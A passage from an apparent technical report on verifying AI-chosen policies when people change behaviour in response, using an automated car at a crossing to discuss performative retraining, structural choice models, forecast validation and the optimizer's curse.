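| 3 | 14% | 1 in 7,000 | 2 | 16% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 16% | 1 in 8,000 | 2 | 17% | 2.1 |

Retraining converges to a share of 18%. In every round, the car passes verification but still breaks the limit. If habits take a year to settle, the four rounds take four years.

Retraining helps here because the verifier learns from the second count that the first proof no longer applies. If the engineers refitted the model and left the car unchanged, the model would become accurate after one round, at 10%, but the risk would stay at two and a half times the limit.

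Retraining can also converge to an outcome that nobody would accept. For example, hospital staff might withdraw treatment from patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 50%. Suppose 30% of these patients die with treatment and 90% die without it. A model fitted to records from before the treatment existed predicts a 90% chance of dying, so staff withdraw treatment and 90% die. Retraining on the new records gives 90% again.

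The model is stable, and its predictions are exact. A model that predicted 30% would also be stable, but its squared loss would be 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the model that predicts 90%. The model that leads to three times as many deaths is therefore also performatively optimal. Fybish and Susnjak list harmful self-fulfilling prophecies among the risks of performative models, and advise against "black-box" retraining wherever errors have severe consequences.

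This example has two stable models because the response jumps at 50%. With a smoother response there would be only one, but the theorem does not guarantee that it would meet any safety limit. A specification that capped deaths at 40% would immediately rule out the 90% model. But to learn that a better outcome was possible, the hospital would have to treat some patients the model predicted would die.

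## Which parts of human choice stay fixed when the policy changes?

An operator can learn from retraining only about policies it has already run. To predict behaviour under a new policy, it has to find something about people that the policy will not change. After Lucas's critique, many economists looked for this in the reasons behind people's choices. A pedestrian may step out more often once cars give way, yet dislike waiting and fear being hit as much as before. A modeller who can measure that dislike and fear in the old traffic can work out what the pedestrian will do when the traffic changes.

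### From behaviour to reasons and back

A structural model of choice specifies people's preferences, their beliefs about what will follow from each option, the constraints they face, and a choice rule that turns these into behaviour. The preferences contain unknown numbers, which the modeller estimates by finding the values at which the model reproduces the recorded behaviour. To predict the response to a new policy, the modeller changes the beliefs and constraints that the policy affects, keeps the estimated preferences, and solves for people's choices again.

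The choice rule does not have to assume that people are rational. Rust (2014), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, quotes Marschak's 1953 definition of a structure, which covers relations describing behaviour, institutions and technology, plus the probabilities of the random terms. Rust points out that this definition requires neither optimisation nor equilibrium. The people in a structural model may hold false beliefs or plan badly, as long as the modeller specifies how.

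One common rule is the logit model of random utility. Each option j has a utility V_j + e_j, and a person picks the option with the highest total. The modeller describes V_j, while e_j stands for everything the modeller cannot see, such as a pedestrian's mood. If the e_j are independent and follow a bell-like, slightly lopsided distribution known as the Gumbel, the probability of choosing option j is

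exp(V_j) / Σ_k exp(V_k).

With two options, the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing an option to the probability of not choosing it) equal the difference between the two values of V.

### The crossing as a structural model

Let c measure how readily vehicles give way, from 0 for the old traffic to 1 for a car that always does. Let a be the appeal of stepping out in front of a car that is certain to give way. It includes the time saved, less anything that puts people off, such as embarrassment. Let b be the fear of being hit in the old traffic, which shrinks in proportion as c rises. The log-odds of stepping out are then

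a − b(1 − c) = (a − b) + bc.

Suppose the true values are a = −2.197 and b = 1.695, so the log-odds are −3.892 + 1.695c. The appeal a is negative because most people wait even when stepping out is safe. The formula gives 2% at c = 0 and 10% at c = 1, the same invented shares as before.

The modellers' records all come from c = 0, where the log-odds are a − b. The modellers can therefore learn that a − b = −3.892, but not the separate values of a and b. Each of the following pairs fits the records perfectly.

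| a | b | Share at c = 0 | Share at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.392 | 0.5 | 2% | 3.3% |
| −2.197 | 1.695 | 2% | 10% |
| 0 | 3.892 | 2% | 50% |

People who barely fear the traffic and barely care about saving time behave just like people who feel strongly about both, until the danger goes away. Economists call this an identification problem. If both preferences are weak, the car that always gives way would pass verification, because the share would stay under the 4% at which the proof fails. Counting for longer at c = 0 would not help distinguish the two cases.

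Data from other values of c would help. Suppose the operator runs the car at two cautious settings and waits for people's habits to settle at each. At c = 0.1, 2.36% of pedestrians step out, and at c = 0.3, 3.28% do. The log-odds are −3.7225 and −3.3835, which differ by 0.339 over a change of 0.2 in c, so b = 0.339/0.2 = 1.695. Either log-odds value then gives a, and the model correctly predicts that 10% step out at c = 1.

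### How much the assumed form matters

A straight line through the same two rates predicts only about 6.5% at c = 1. Because the data are identical, the gap between 6.5% and 10% comes entirely from the assumed form of choice. Other forms give different predictions, as the table below shows. Probit is the random-utility model with normally distributed noise. The last row assumes that half the pedestrians never notice what the car does and keep stepping out 2% of the time.

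| Assumed form | Share at c = 1 | Largest c that keeps the share at 4% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 6.5% | 0.46 |
| Probit | 9.0% | 0.43 |
| Logit | 10.0% | 0.42 |
| Logit, half never notice | 12.9% | 0.41 |

All four fit both observed rates exactly. A third measurement between those two would hardly help, because at c = 0.2 the logit predicts 2.78% and the straight line predicts 2.82%, and telling them apart reliably would take more than 1.5 million encounters. At c = 0.6 they predict 5.3% and 4.7%, and about 9,000 encounters would be enough, but both predicted rates exceed the 4% safety limit.

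Rust considers identification the most fundamental limit on structural modelling, because data cannot distinguish between competing theories without extra assumptions, often about the form of an equation. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, recalls that some published structural estimates of how taxes and wages affect hours of work were absurd. Such results led many economists to give up explicit models and measure the effects of policies by experiment.

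Structural modellers reply that every approach relies on assumptions. An experiment at c = 0.3 measures the effect of c = 0.3, and anyone who uses it to judge c = 1 has assumed some curve between them. Heckman complains that some economists mistake a failure to state assumptions for an absence of them. The reply is fair, but it doesn't make the logit right, so the verifier should treat the form of choice as one more assumption that might be wrong.

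### Choices that look ahead

A pedestrian's decision to step out is over in seconds, but many choices affect which options people have later. In 1987 Rust modelled how Harold Zurcher, who ran bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. Each month Zurcher could keep a bus's engine and risk a breakdown or pay for a new one. In models of this kind, known as dynamic discrete choice, the value of a decision d in state x (here, the engine's mileage) is

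V(x, d) = u(x, d) + g E[W(x′) | x, d].

Here u is the immediate payoff, g is the weight on the future, and W(x′) is the value of arriving in the next state x′ and choosing well from there on. The logit formula then applies to V. Once the modeller has estimated the costs in u, they can change the price of an engine and solve again for the mileage at which Zurcher would replace one.

People's expectations about policy enter the model through E. A manager who expects a subsidy on engines next year gains by waiting to buy, and the model includes that gain. The investment equations Lucas examined missed this effect when they were applied to temporary tax credits.

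The computer time needed to find W grows exponentially with the number of variables in x, so modellers have to keep their models simple. Rust also doubts that people solve such problems in their heads. They may follow rules of thumb that are much easier to compute, but then too many rules may fit the same behaviour.

Inverse reinforcement learning, from machine learning, is closely related to this method. It looks for a reward function that would explain an agent's observed actions in a Markov decision process. One popular version even uses a logit rule, in which the probability of a sequence of actions rises exponentially with its total reward.

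Here too, more than one reward can explain the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because an agent that cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another. Less trivial cases cause more trouble. Suppose a commuter always takes the footbridge instead of the crossing, either because she fears the traffic or because she likes the view. As long as the traffic stays the same, both rewards predict that she will keep using the bridge, so the ambiguity does no harm. When cars start giving way, the first reward predicts that she will switch to the crossing and the second that she will not. As in the crossing example, the remedy is to watch the same people under conditions that differ in the relevant respect.

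### Gaming at a known cost

A structural model can also correct a published prediction for the gaming it provokes. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, work this out for linear predictions; the second author is the Goodhart of Goodhart's law. A statistician fits a model to clean historical data, giving feature j a weight w_j, and then publishes it. Future applicants want a high prediction. As in the Nairobi experiment's cost model, they raise feature j by its reward divided by its difficulty, w_j/k_j, which costs them ½w_j²/k_j. If the statistician ignores this, every prediction will be too high by

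Σ_j w_j² / k_j,

which Hennessy and Goodhart call Goodhart bias.

For example, if two features have weights of 2 and 1 and both cost parameters are 1, applicants raise the features by 2 and 1, and the model's predictions for them are 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 points too high. The statistician can correct this by subtracting 5 from the model's constant term and leaving the weights unchanged.

If the cost depends on the percentage change in a feature, the weights must shrink instead. Hennessy and Goodhart give a general method that covers both cases. For each candidate set of weights, the statistician works out how people in the old data would have gamed it and measures the error on the altered data, then chooses the set with the smallest error.

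The correction makes the predictions accurate, but it does not stop the gaming. In the example, each applicant still spends 2.5 on changes that gain nothing overall, because anyone who stopped would get a lower score. The correction is exact only because everyone in the example faces the same cost and the statistician knows it. In Nairobi, where costs differed between people and the researchers had to estimate them, a similar correction removed only part of the error.

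### Policies that change preferences

All of this assumes that preferences stay fixed, but sometimes they change. Rust's example is welfare in the United States. Robert Moffitt found that only 69% of eligible families took part in the main programme of the time, and economists explained the gap by including stigma among the deterrents to applying. But a government can change the stigma. Rust says that the Reagan and Clinton administrations used the media to discredit people who claimed welfare or disability benefits. A model that treats stigma as fixed would then miss part of a reform's effect.

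Kenneth Wolpin, whose book Rust reviewed, granted that some of his own policy experiments would not be credible if a new policy carried a different stigma from the old one. Rust warns that someone could one day make the same critique of structural models that Lucas made of their predecessors. He still concludes that economists have more to gain by using and testing theory than by doing without it.

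The appeal a at the crossing may not stay fixed either. If it includes a reluctance to make a driver brake, it may change when there is no driver, as the economic games with AI agents suggest. If a rose by 0.5, the share at c = 1 would be 15.5% instead of 10%. The operator can avoid this error by estimating a and b from people's behaviour around the automated car, as in the example, instead of around human drivers. But these estimates could still become outdated, because children who grow up among cars that always stop may never acquire the fear that b measures.

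One reply is to model how preferences change. Heckman pointed out to Rust that such models exist, and Rust answered that it was unclear which deeper quantities would then stay fixed. Leonid Hurwicz gave a more modest reply in 1962 by defining structure relative to the changes under consideration. On his definition, the parameter *a* can be structural for a change in how readily the car gives way but not for a change from human drivers to software. The invariance is least plausible for AI systems meant to influence people, such as those that recommend videos or try to persuade, because their policies act directly on preferences.

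### When people expect the advice

Even when preferences stay fixed, a structural estimate can be wrong if people already expect the policy that the study will recommend. *Equilibrium Counterfactuals* (Chemla and Hennessy, 2019) starts from the observation that modellers usually assume people expect the present policy to continue. But the study is meant to change the policy, and people may know that.

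One example concerns the cost of hiring. In a simplified version, a firm's average hiring is q/(RK), where q is the value of an extra worker, R is the level of regulation the firm expects, and K is a cost that an economist wants to estimate. In this illustration, which uses invented figures, regulation is now 1, the best level is 1.4 − K, and the true K is 0.8, so the government should cut regulation to 0.6. Firms think there is a 50% chance that the government will act on the economist's report.

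The economist assumes that firms expect regulation to stay at 1, but they expect a cut and so hire more. The economist takes the extra hiring as a sign that hiring is cheap and estimates K at 0.686. The government uses this estimate to set regulation at 1.4 − 0.686 = 0.714. This cut is too small, but the firms expected exactly this level, so nothing happens that would expose the mistake.

Chemla and Hennessy prove that the estimate is unbiased only if the present policy is the best one. Otherwise it can be too high or too low, and in some cases it falls when the true value rises. They also calibrated a standard model of company debt to the 2017 US tax cut. Firms that expect lower taxes borrow less, because the tax deduction for interest will be worth less. An economist who overlooks this attributes the low borrowing to fear of bankruptcy and, in their calibration, overstates the cost of bankruptcy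 eightfold.

Their remedy is to model people as expecting the advice. The economist starts with a provisional recommendation, estimates K assuming that firms expect it, works out the best policy for that K, and repeats the process with that policy as the new recommendation. If the firms in the example know that the economist works this way, the successive estimates of K are 0.64, 0.727 and 0.765, approaching 0.8, and the advice approaches 0.6. The method works only if the data meet certain conditions, and a statistic that could be used to estimate K if nobody acted on the estimate may give no information about K once somebody does.

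The argument also makes the strong assumption that people can foresee the economist's report. The argument matters most for choices with lasting consequences. An earlier draft by Chemla and Hennessy extends it to any organisation that estimates something about forward-looking people and may then act on the estimate, including firms that set prices from data. During a trial of an AI system that sets electricity prices, for example, households will buy a battery only if they expect the system to stay. The results then reflect their expectations as well as their preferences. The problem is smaller at the crossing, because a pedestrian's decision to step out today does not depend on how cars will behave next year.

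### Marschak's maxim

Many of these difficulties shrink if the modeller estimates only what a particular policy question requires. Marschak noted in 1953 that this is rarely the whole structure, a point Heckman calls Marschak's maxim. Many questions need only certain combinations of the structural parameters, which are often much easier to identify than the parameters themselves. Only those combinations have to stay fixed, and only under the policies in question.

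The appeal a combines several things, including the value of time and embarrassment. An operator can predict the effect of a car that gives way more readily without separating them, because the car changes none of them. Shorter waiting times would change the time saved but not the embarrassment, so predicting their effect would require separating them. For a car that always gives way, the log-odds are just a, so b is not needed either. An operator who could observe a at a similar crossing where such cars already run would not need to know anything about fear.

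The table of assumed forms also illustrates the maxim. The four forms predict shares from 6.5% to 12.9% at c = 1, but they all imply that the operator can raise c to between 0.41 and 0.46 before the share passes 4%. The assumed form matters much less for the second result because those values of c are close to the data.

In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) apply the maxim more ambitiously, to monetary policy. They ask how an economy would respond to a shock, such as a rise in firms' costs, if the central bank followed a different rule for setting interest rates. They assume that the economy's equations are linear and that policy affects households and firms only through the current and future interest rates they expect. An expected path of rates then has the same effect whether it comes from a rule or from an announced departure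 from the rule.

A researcher who has measured the effects of surprise rate changes, and of news about later ones, can therefore combine these effects to imitate a new rule. If the shock lasts for two periods, the researcher must find the size of a surprise change now and the size of a change announced now for the next period. The new rule must hold in both periods, which gives two equations for these two unknowns. By solving them, the researcher can work out how the economy would behave under the new rule without using preferences in the calculation.

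Christopher Sims and Tao Zha earlier proposed a similar method that uses a new surprise in every period. Policy then ends up following the new rule, but people never expected it to, so Lucas's objection still applies. McKay and Wolf put all the news about policy at the start, so people expect the new rule from the beginning.

The exact method requires measuring the effects of news about every future period, and economists have measured only a few of these effects. McKay and Wolf used two well-known series of monetary surprises, one with a brief effect on interest rates and one with a more gradual effect, and looked for the mixture that came closest to each new rule. For a shock to investment, the fit was good for several rules but not for one that holds the interest rate fixed. *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression* (Fujiwara and Pagan, 2024)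 argues that the required effects cannot be recovered from the data, because including news shocks makes the number of shocks larger than the number of observable variables. In later lecture slides, Wolf relies on economic models to extrapolate to the unmeasured effects.

The assumptions also exclude some policies. The equations are linear around a fixed long-run state, so the method suits a change in how the bank reacts to ups and downs better than a change in its inflation target. It fails if the bank knows things the public does not and people try to infer them from its decisions.

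At the crossing, the corresponding assumption is that pedestrians respond only to how they expect a vehicle to behave. If so, an operator could learn how they would respond to the automated car by telling human drivers to give way more often. But the job applicants responded merely to being told that the assessor was an AI, so pedestrians may also respond to a car being automated.

### What a verifier needs from the model

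A verifier that relies on a structural model needs the modellers to state the class of policies across which they claim its estimated parameters stay fixed. For the crossing, the class might be cars of the same size and speed that differ only in how readily they give way. Without such a statement, the verifier cannot tell whether the estimates cover a new policy, and nobody can test the claim.

It also needs bounds on the parameters, because small errors in them grow as the prediction moves away from the data. If the operator observed 10,000 encounters in each of the two settings, a 95% confidence interval for the share at c = 1 would run from 5.4% to 17.8%. With 1,000 encounters in each, it would run from 1.3% to 48%, which is too wide to be much use.

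With the best estimates and a logit, the share stays within 4% up to c = 0.42, so the verifier can approve settings up to that value. If it instead uses the upper end of the interval from the larger samples, it can approve settings only up to 0.34, slightly above the 0.3 that the operator has already tried. In this case, sampling error reduces the permitted range more than the choice between the four forms does.

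The confidence interval does not account for changes outside the stated class. Suppose the operator adds a light to show when the car is about to stop. The car still gives way as readily as before, so c is the same, but people can more easily tell what it will do. A logit measures a and b relative to the size of the random part of people's choices, and less confusion would make that part smaller. If the light halved it, a and b would both double, and the predicted share at c = 1 would be 1.2% instead of 10%. The light might also make people bolder, as the earlier experiments with automated vehicles suggest, which would raise the share. The verifier cannot determine from the old estimates which effect is larger.

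## How well do models predict behaviour under a policy nobody has tried?

Economists sometimes predict how people will respond to a new policy shortly before a government introduces it, and can then compare the prediction with what people did. These comparisons are rare, but they are the best evidence of how much error a verifier should allow for, because a confidence interval is calculated on the assumption that the model has the right form.

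### A railway that had not opened

In the early 1970s, engineers were building the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway around San Francisco. Planners usually forecast travel with gravity models, which assume that travel between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that it was very hard to get a useful answer from such a model about a new railway.

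Daniel McFadden modelled individual commuters instead, using the logit model of choice. He described each way of getting to work by features such as waiting time, and estimated from existing journeys how much each feature mattered. He could then add BART to the model as one more option with its own features. His team surveyed commuters before the trains ran, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when BART was in service.

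| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of journeys to work. BART's planners also expected 258,500 riders a day in 1975 and got 131,400, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016). An error of this size is typical for a railway. *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%* (Steins, 2005) summarises a study of 27 rail projects whose forecasts were too high by 106% on average.

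McFadden's forecast for BART was off by only a tenth of a percentage point, but he admits that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". The model overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus. The other rows of the table are a better guide to its accuracy. Its prediction for driving alone was 4.1 points too low, and its prediction for buses was 22% too high. Nobody could have known before 1975 which prediction would be most accurate.

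A verifier that relied on this record would allow for an error of about a fifth of any predicted share. At the crossing, a predicted 3.5% could then mean an actual 4.2%, above the 4% at which the proof fails.

The comparison also covers only the first years of service. About thirty years after it opened, BART was carrying roughly 313,000 trips a weekday. ACCESS Magazine attributes the growth to a larger population, new lines, worse traffic and the maturing of the system. A model of commuters' choices in 1975 could not have predicted most of those changes.

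### A subsidy predicted from families who did not get it

In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended school. The payments averaged $55 a month, about a quarter of family income. The government chose at random which of 506 villages would join first. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) estimated a structural model using only families who had received no subsidy, either because they lived in control villages or because payments in their village had not yet started. They then predicted how the payments would change school attendance and compared the prediction with the experiment's results.

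Nobody in the data had ever been paid to go to school, but some children could earn more than others by working, so school cost some families more in lost wages. In an invented example, a family has an income of 100 and its child could earn 30. With a subsidy of 10 for attending, the family has 110 if the child goes to school and 130 if the child works. An unsubsidised family with an income of 110 and a child who could earn 20 faces the same choice. If the two families have the same preferences, the second family's behaviour predicts how the first would respond to the subsidy.

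In Todd and Wolpin's actual model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. A family with three children aged 12 to 15 has up to 54 options. The model also includes three types of family, which differ in how much they value schooling and in other ways that the researchers cannot observe directly.

They found that the predictions tracked the experimental results closely. The model was less accurate on some of the behaviour it had been fitted to. It predicted that school attendance would fall by 11.8% for boys and 9.4% for girls between the ages of 11 and 12, when children finish primary school. The actual falls were 9.2% and 7.3%, so both predictions were nearly 30% too large. The wages it predicted for working girls were 28% too high. A model can therefore be good enough to guide a subsidy and still have errors that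 would matter in a proof with a narrow margin.

The method depends on parents treating a peso from the programme like a peso of wages. But PROGRESA also requires children to attend at least 85% of school days, which teachers verify, and a family might respond to that pressure as well as to the money. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago allowed the subsidy and wages to have different effects, but this required data from families who were receiving the subsidy. Families in the control villages may also have expected to join later, which would bias the estimates in the way that Chemla and Hennessy describe. Todd and Wolpin concluded that there was no strong evidence of this, because their model fitted the year before the programme and the year after equally well.

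Two earlier tests gave mixed results. In 1982 a firm offered a bonus to workers over 55 who retired, and Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise later used data from before the offer to predict how many would accept. Their structural model did better than a simpler statistical one. Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin used young men's careers up to age 26 to forecast their later jobs. Their structural model did better than a non-structural model for white-collar work, but worse for blue-collar work.

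Todd and Wolpin favour tests like these over a good fit because modellers usually adjust a model until it fits the data they have, so the fit is weak evidence of how well the model will predict other data. Testing a model's predictions against the results of a programme that began after the modellers had finished would be stricter still, but very few structural models have been tested this way.

### Fixed parameters that moved

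Structural models can fail because the quantities they treat as fixed may change with policy, and a single comparison can miss this. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez tested this in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2008). They let the parameters of a standard model of the American economy drift over time, and the people in the model knew the parameters might drift.

One of those parameters is the share of firms that get a chance to change their prices in a given quarter, which most models treat as fixed. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez found that the pricing parameters changed over time, and that the changes were correlated with inflation. This makes sense, since a firm that leaves its prices alone loses more when inflation is high. But a central bank that used the model to choose a policy with higher inflation would then change one of the parameters it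 had relied on, so Lucas's objection to the old models also applies to one of the models that replaced them.

Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide (2013) found a related problem in a simulated economy whose households differ in wealth and productivity. They ran it under several tax and spending policies, then fitted the usual simplified model, in which one typical household stands in for everyone. The estimates of that household's preferences changed when fiscal policy changed, although the simulated households' preferences had stayed the same. A new policy alters who works and who saves, and the simplified model can represent this only as a change in preferences.

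The resulting errors in predicting behaviour under new policies were large compared with the model's own uncertainty intervals. A verifier would normally take its margin from those intervals, so the margin would be too small. In the crossing example, the model also uses a single pair of values for appeal and fear to represent everybody. If cautious people start using the crossing once cars give way, the average fear among its users rises, even if no one has become more fearful.

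### Learned models inside and outside their training range

A neural network can learn to forecast an economy well without any theory of why it moves. In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025), a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, predicted American interest rates on data it had not seen with an accuracy of 0.710, against 0.484 for a standard regression on past values. However, the economists Lucas criticised also forecast well, so this result does not show how the transformer would perform if the central bank changed its rule.

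In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) tested this on economies simulated with structural models of forward-looking households and firms, where the true response to any rule is known. Xu trained several learners on data from one policy rule, then changed the rule and measured their errors in standard deviations of the training data. Xu also trained the same learners on equally large samples that covered many rules and rare shocks. The table gives the errors under the new rule for a simple linear model and a transformer.

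| What the new rule does | Linear, one rule | Linear, many rules | Transformer, one rule | Transformer, many rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises government spending and makes it more persistent | 0.69 | 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Doubles the central bank's response to inflation | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Stabilises public debt more aggressively | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Makes two central banks respond to the exchange rate | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

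In the first economy, the transformer's error of 2.91 is far above the learners' errors under the old rule, which were between 0.004 and 0.08. The errors in the other rows are modest. Xu's explanation is that the last three rules make the economy fluctuate less, so it stays within conditions the learners had already seen, whereas the spending rule moves it into new ones. Other changes that moved the economy into new conditions also produced large errors. Cheaper entry for new firms raised the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4, and the errors in this and two similar experiments ranged from 3.3 to 18.9.

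So whether a prediction is an interpolation depends on the conditions the policy leads to, and the size of the rule change is a poor guide. In the second row, the central bank doubled its response and the learners still predicted adequately.

Training on many rules helped most where the errors were largest. Xu points out that the wide training data span the rules used in the test, so the improvement shows what interpolation can do. Xu has not yet run the harder test of withholding one band of rules from the training data. The task was also easy, because the learners predicted only one period ahead and received that period's shocks as an input. The extra data came from the same structural model that defined the truth, whereas in a real economy a wrong theory would produce wrong training data.

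Knowing the right theory did not guarantee accuracy either. For the first economy, Xu also tried a linear approximation to the true equations. Under shocks five times the normal size, its error was about 0.80, compared with 0.37 for a simple neural network trained only on ordinary data.

A smaller experiment had a more favourable result. In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, arpitrage and Imas trained a transformer on data from a simulated economy and tested it on settings it had not seen, including new policy rules. Its forecasts followed the true path closely. When a single shock hit the economy, the transformer usually predicted the right direction of the response at first and roughly the right size later, but it also predicted swings back and forth that did not occur. A regression of the kind Lucas criticised had a mean squared error about ten times as large as the transformer's.

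Readers objected that the transformer had an advantage because it received the new settings and the shocks as inputs. In a second version it saw only the economy's observable variables, and it still beat a Kalman filter, a standard statistical method for tracking a system from incomplete observations. The two economists do not claim that the result would hold under an extreme change of policy. The errors in timing matter to a verifier because a bound on collisions over a year might hold despite them, but a bound for every single week might not.

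Economists working with real data face the same division between near and distant policies. In *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026) note that existing studies measure the effects of surprises in short-term interest rates. Those measurements are enough to evaluate a near-term change in policy, but evaluating a more persistent change requires a structural model to extrapolate from them.

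The crossing has a similar limit. The assumed forms of choice gave nearly the same predictions between the two settings the operator had tried, but different ones at c = 1. BART required less extrapolation than it seemed to, because a new railway has travel times and costs much like those of a bus or a car. By contrast, a light that signals the car's intentions has no counterpart in the old traffic.

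### Simulated people

Other researchers train networks to imitate people directly. Raphael Koster and colleagues (2022) did this with an online investment game. Players decide how much of their money to put into a common fund, which grows and is then divided among them according to a rule. The researchers trained simulated players on the choices of real ones, then used them to train an AI system to find a rule that the simulated players would vote for.

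They then tried the rule on new people, who played under it and under rules that humans had proposed. A majority voted for the AI's rule, which compensated players who had started with less and gave little to those who contributed little. The researchers also optimised a rule against simulated players who only maximised their own winnings, and real people preferred the rule that came from the imitations. This is a success in predicting behaviour under a new policy, but a limited one, because the game was the same and a vote shows only which of two rules people prefer. The simulated players' contributions could have differed considerably from those of real people, and the AI's rule could still have won.

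Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) built a much broader model, Centaur, by fine-tuning a language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than specialised psychological models did in nearly every experiment, and it did well on some experiments that were not in the training data.

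Critics have questioned whether Centaur understands the experiments. When one group removed the task instructions, Centaur still often predicted participants' choices well, which suggests that it relies partly on patterns in earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Another group found that Centaur behaved differently from people when it simulated a whole experiment by itself. In the usual test, Centaur predicts each choice after seeing the person's actual earlier choices, so its errors don't carry over into later predictions. A verifier needs a model that can simulate the whole sequence, because there are no real choices to feed in before deployment.

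General-purpose language models can also simulate the participants in an experiment. An old experiment's results may be in a model's training data, so the convincing tests use results that were unpublished when that data ended. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions of the treatment effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and 0.90 for the unpublished ones. But GPT-4 tended to overestimate the size of the effects, which a high correlation can hide. Predicting double every true effect would give a perfect correlation, but at the crossing it would mean predicting a rise from 2% to 5% when the real rise was from 2% to 3.5%.

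In 2025 Benjamin Manning and John Horton ran an experiment designed to test predictions in new settings. They created a population of 883,320 new games and had people play a random sample of 1,500. Language-model agents tuned beforehand on human play in a few related games predicted people's opening moves better than untuned agents or game theory did.

Predicting individuals is harder. Another group in 2025 built a "digital twin" of each member of a survey panel from that person's earlier answers, and gave the twins and the humans the same 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's. A verifier at the crossing could tolerate the low correlation, since it needs the overall share rather than each pedestrian's decision. The reduced variation is more serious, because the few people who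 behave unusually may cause much of the risk.

### When the model chooses the policy

In most of these tests, somebody chose the policy for reasons that had little to do with the model's errors. But developers of an AI system will often use the model to compare many policies and deploy the one with the best predicted result. The prediction for that policy is more likely than the others to be too favourable.

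Suppose an operator is comparing settings for the car at the crossing, and every setting would actually lead 5% of people to step out. The model's prediction for each setting has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the verifier passes a setting if the prediction is 4% or less. In this invented example, the more settings the operator compares, the lower the lowest prediction tends to be, and the more likely it is to pass.

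| Settings compared | Lowest prediction, on average | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2% |
| 10 | 4.2% | 21% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.4% | almost 100% |

The model is unbiased and equally accurate in every row, so the bias comes from the search. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006, and it affects anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate. Error sizes measured on policies chosen in advance, like McFadden's or Todd and Wolpin's, are therefore too small for a policy selected using the model.

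Real models have errors that vary smoothly from one policy to the next, so a search over policies will move towards those that the model makes look better than they are. Suppose the model is the straight line through the shares at c = 0.1 and c = 0.3, but the true shares follow the logit. An operator who wants the car to give way as readily as possible will choose the highest setting that the line allows, which is about 0.46. The true share there is 4.2%, over the limit. At a randomly chosen setting below 0.46, the same small error would probably have done no harm. Optimising as far as the specification permits leads to the limit, where any underestimate of the share violates it.

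Published gains from optimised policies are often estimated with a model rather than measured. In *Economic World Model* (2026), language-model agents used a learned simulation of households to choose tax policies. Under an economic shock, they reached a simulated GDP 10.29% higher than agents without the simulation. The simulated distribution of household consumption overlapped with the real one by 94.9%. This is good evidence that the simulation is accurate under the tax policies of the time, but weak evidence that it is accurate under the policies the agents chose, which produced the gain. Todd and Wolpin used their model to find a subsidy schedule that it predicted would raise schooling more than PROGRESA at a similar cost. The experiment had tested the model's predictions for the existing schedule, but not for the new one.

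A simulation of people who adapt can still mispredict how real people will respond to a new policy. *The AI Economist* (2021) describes a tax policy trained together with simulated workers who learned to respond to it, and states that the framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique". This is true within the simulation, where the workers adjust to each new tax. But the researchers chose what the simulated workers want and how they learn. If real workers differ, for example by moving income between years in ways the simulation does not allow, the optimiser may settle on a tax that they could easily avoid.

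The verifier offers no protection if it uses the same behavioural model as the optimiser, because a policy that benefits from an error in the optimiser's predictions will benefit from the same error in the proof. An operator can reduce this problem by setting aside some records and fitting a second model to them for the verifier alone. In the example with independent errors, the best setting found in a search over 100 would then pass with a probability of 2%, as if there had been no search. The operator has to use the second model sparingly, because searching for a policy that also passes it would bring the bias back. A second model of the same form, fitted to the same past traffic, would also repeat any error that comes from the form. If both models are straight lines, a setting of about 0.46 will pass under both.

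## How can the range of uncertainty be made to depend on the decision?

A verifier that uses a fixed range for the share of people stepping out needs a range wide enough for every policy the operator might choose. If one policy would bring the share to 10%, the range must include 10% even when the verifier is checking a policy that would hardly change anyone's behaviour. Researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of planning decisions, avoid this by letting the range vary with the decision. They call this decision-dependent or endogenous uncertainty.

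### A bound that moves with the policy

As before, c measures how readily the car gives way, from 0 to 1. Suppose the modellers can defend the following bound on s, the share of people who step out:

0 ≤ s ≤ 0.02 + 0.08c.

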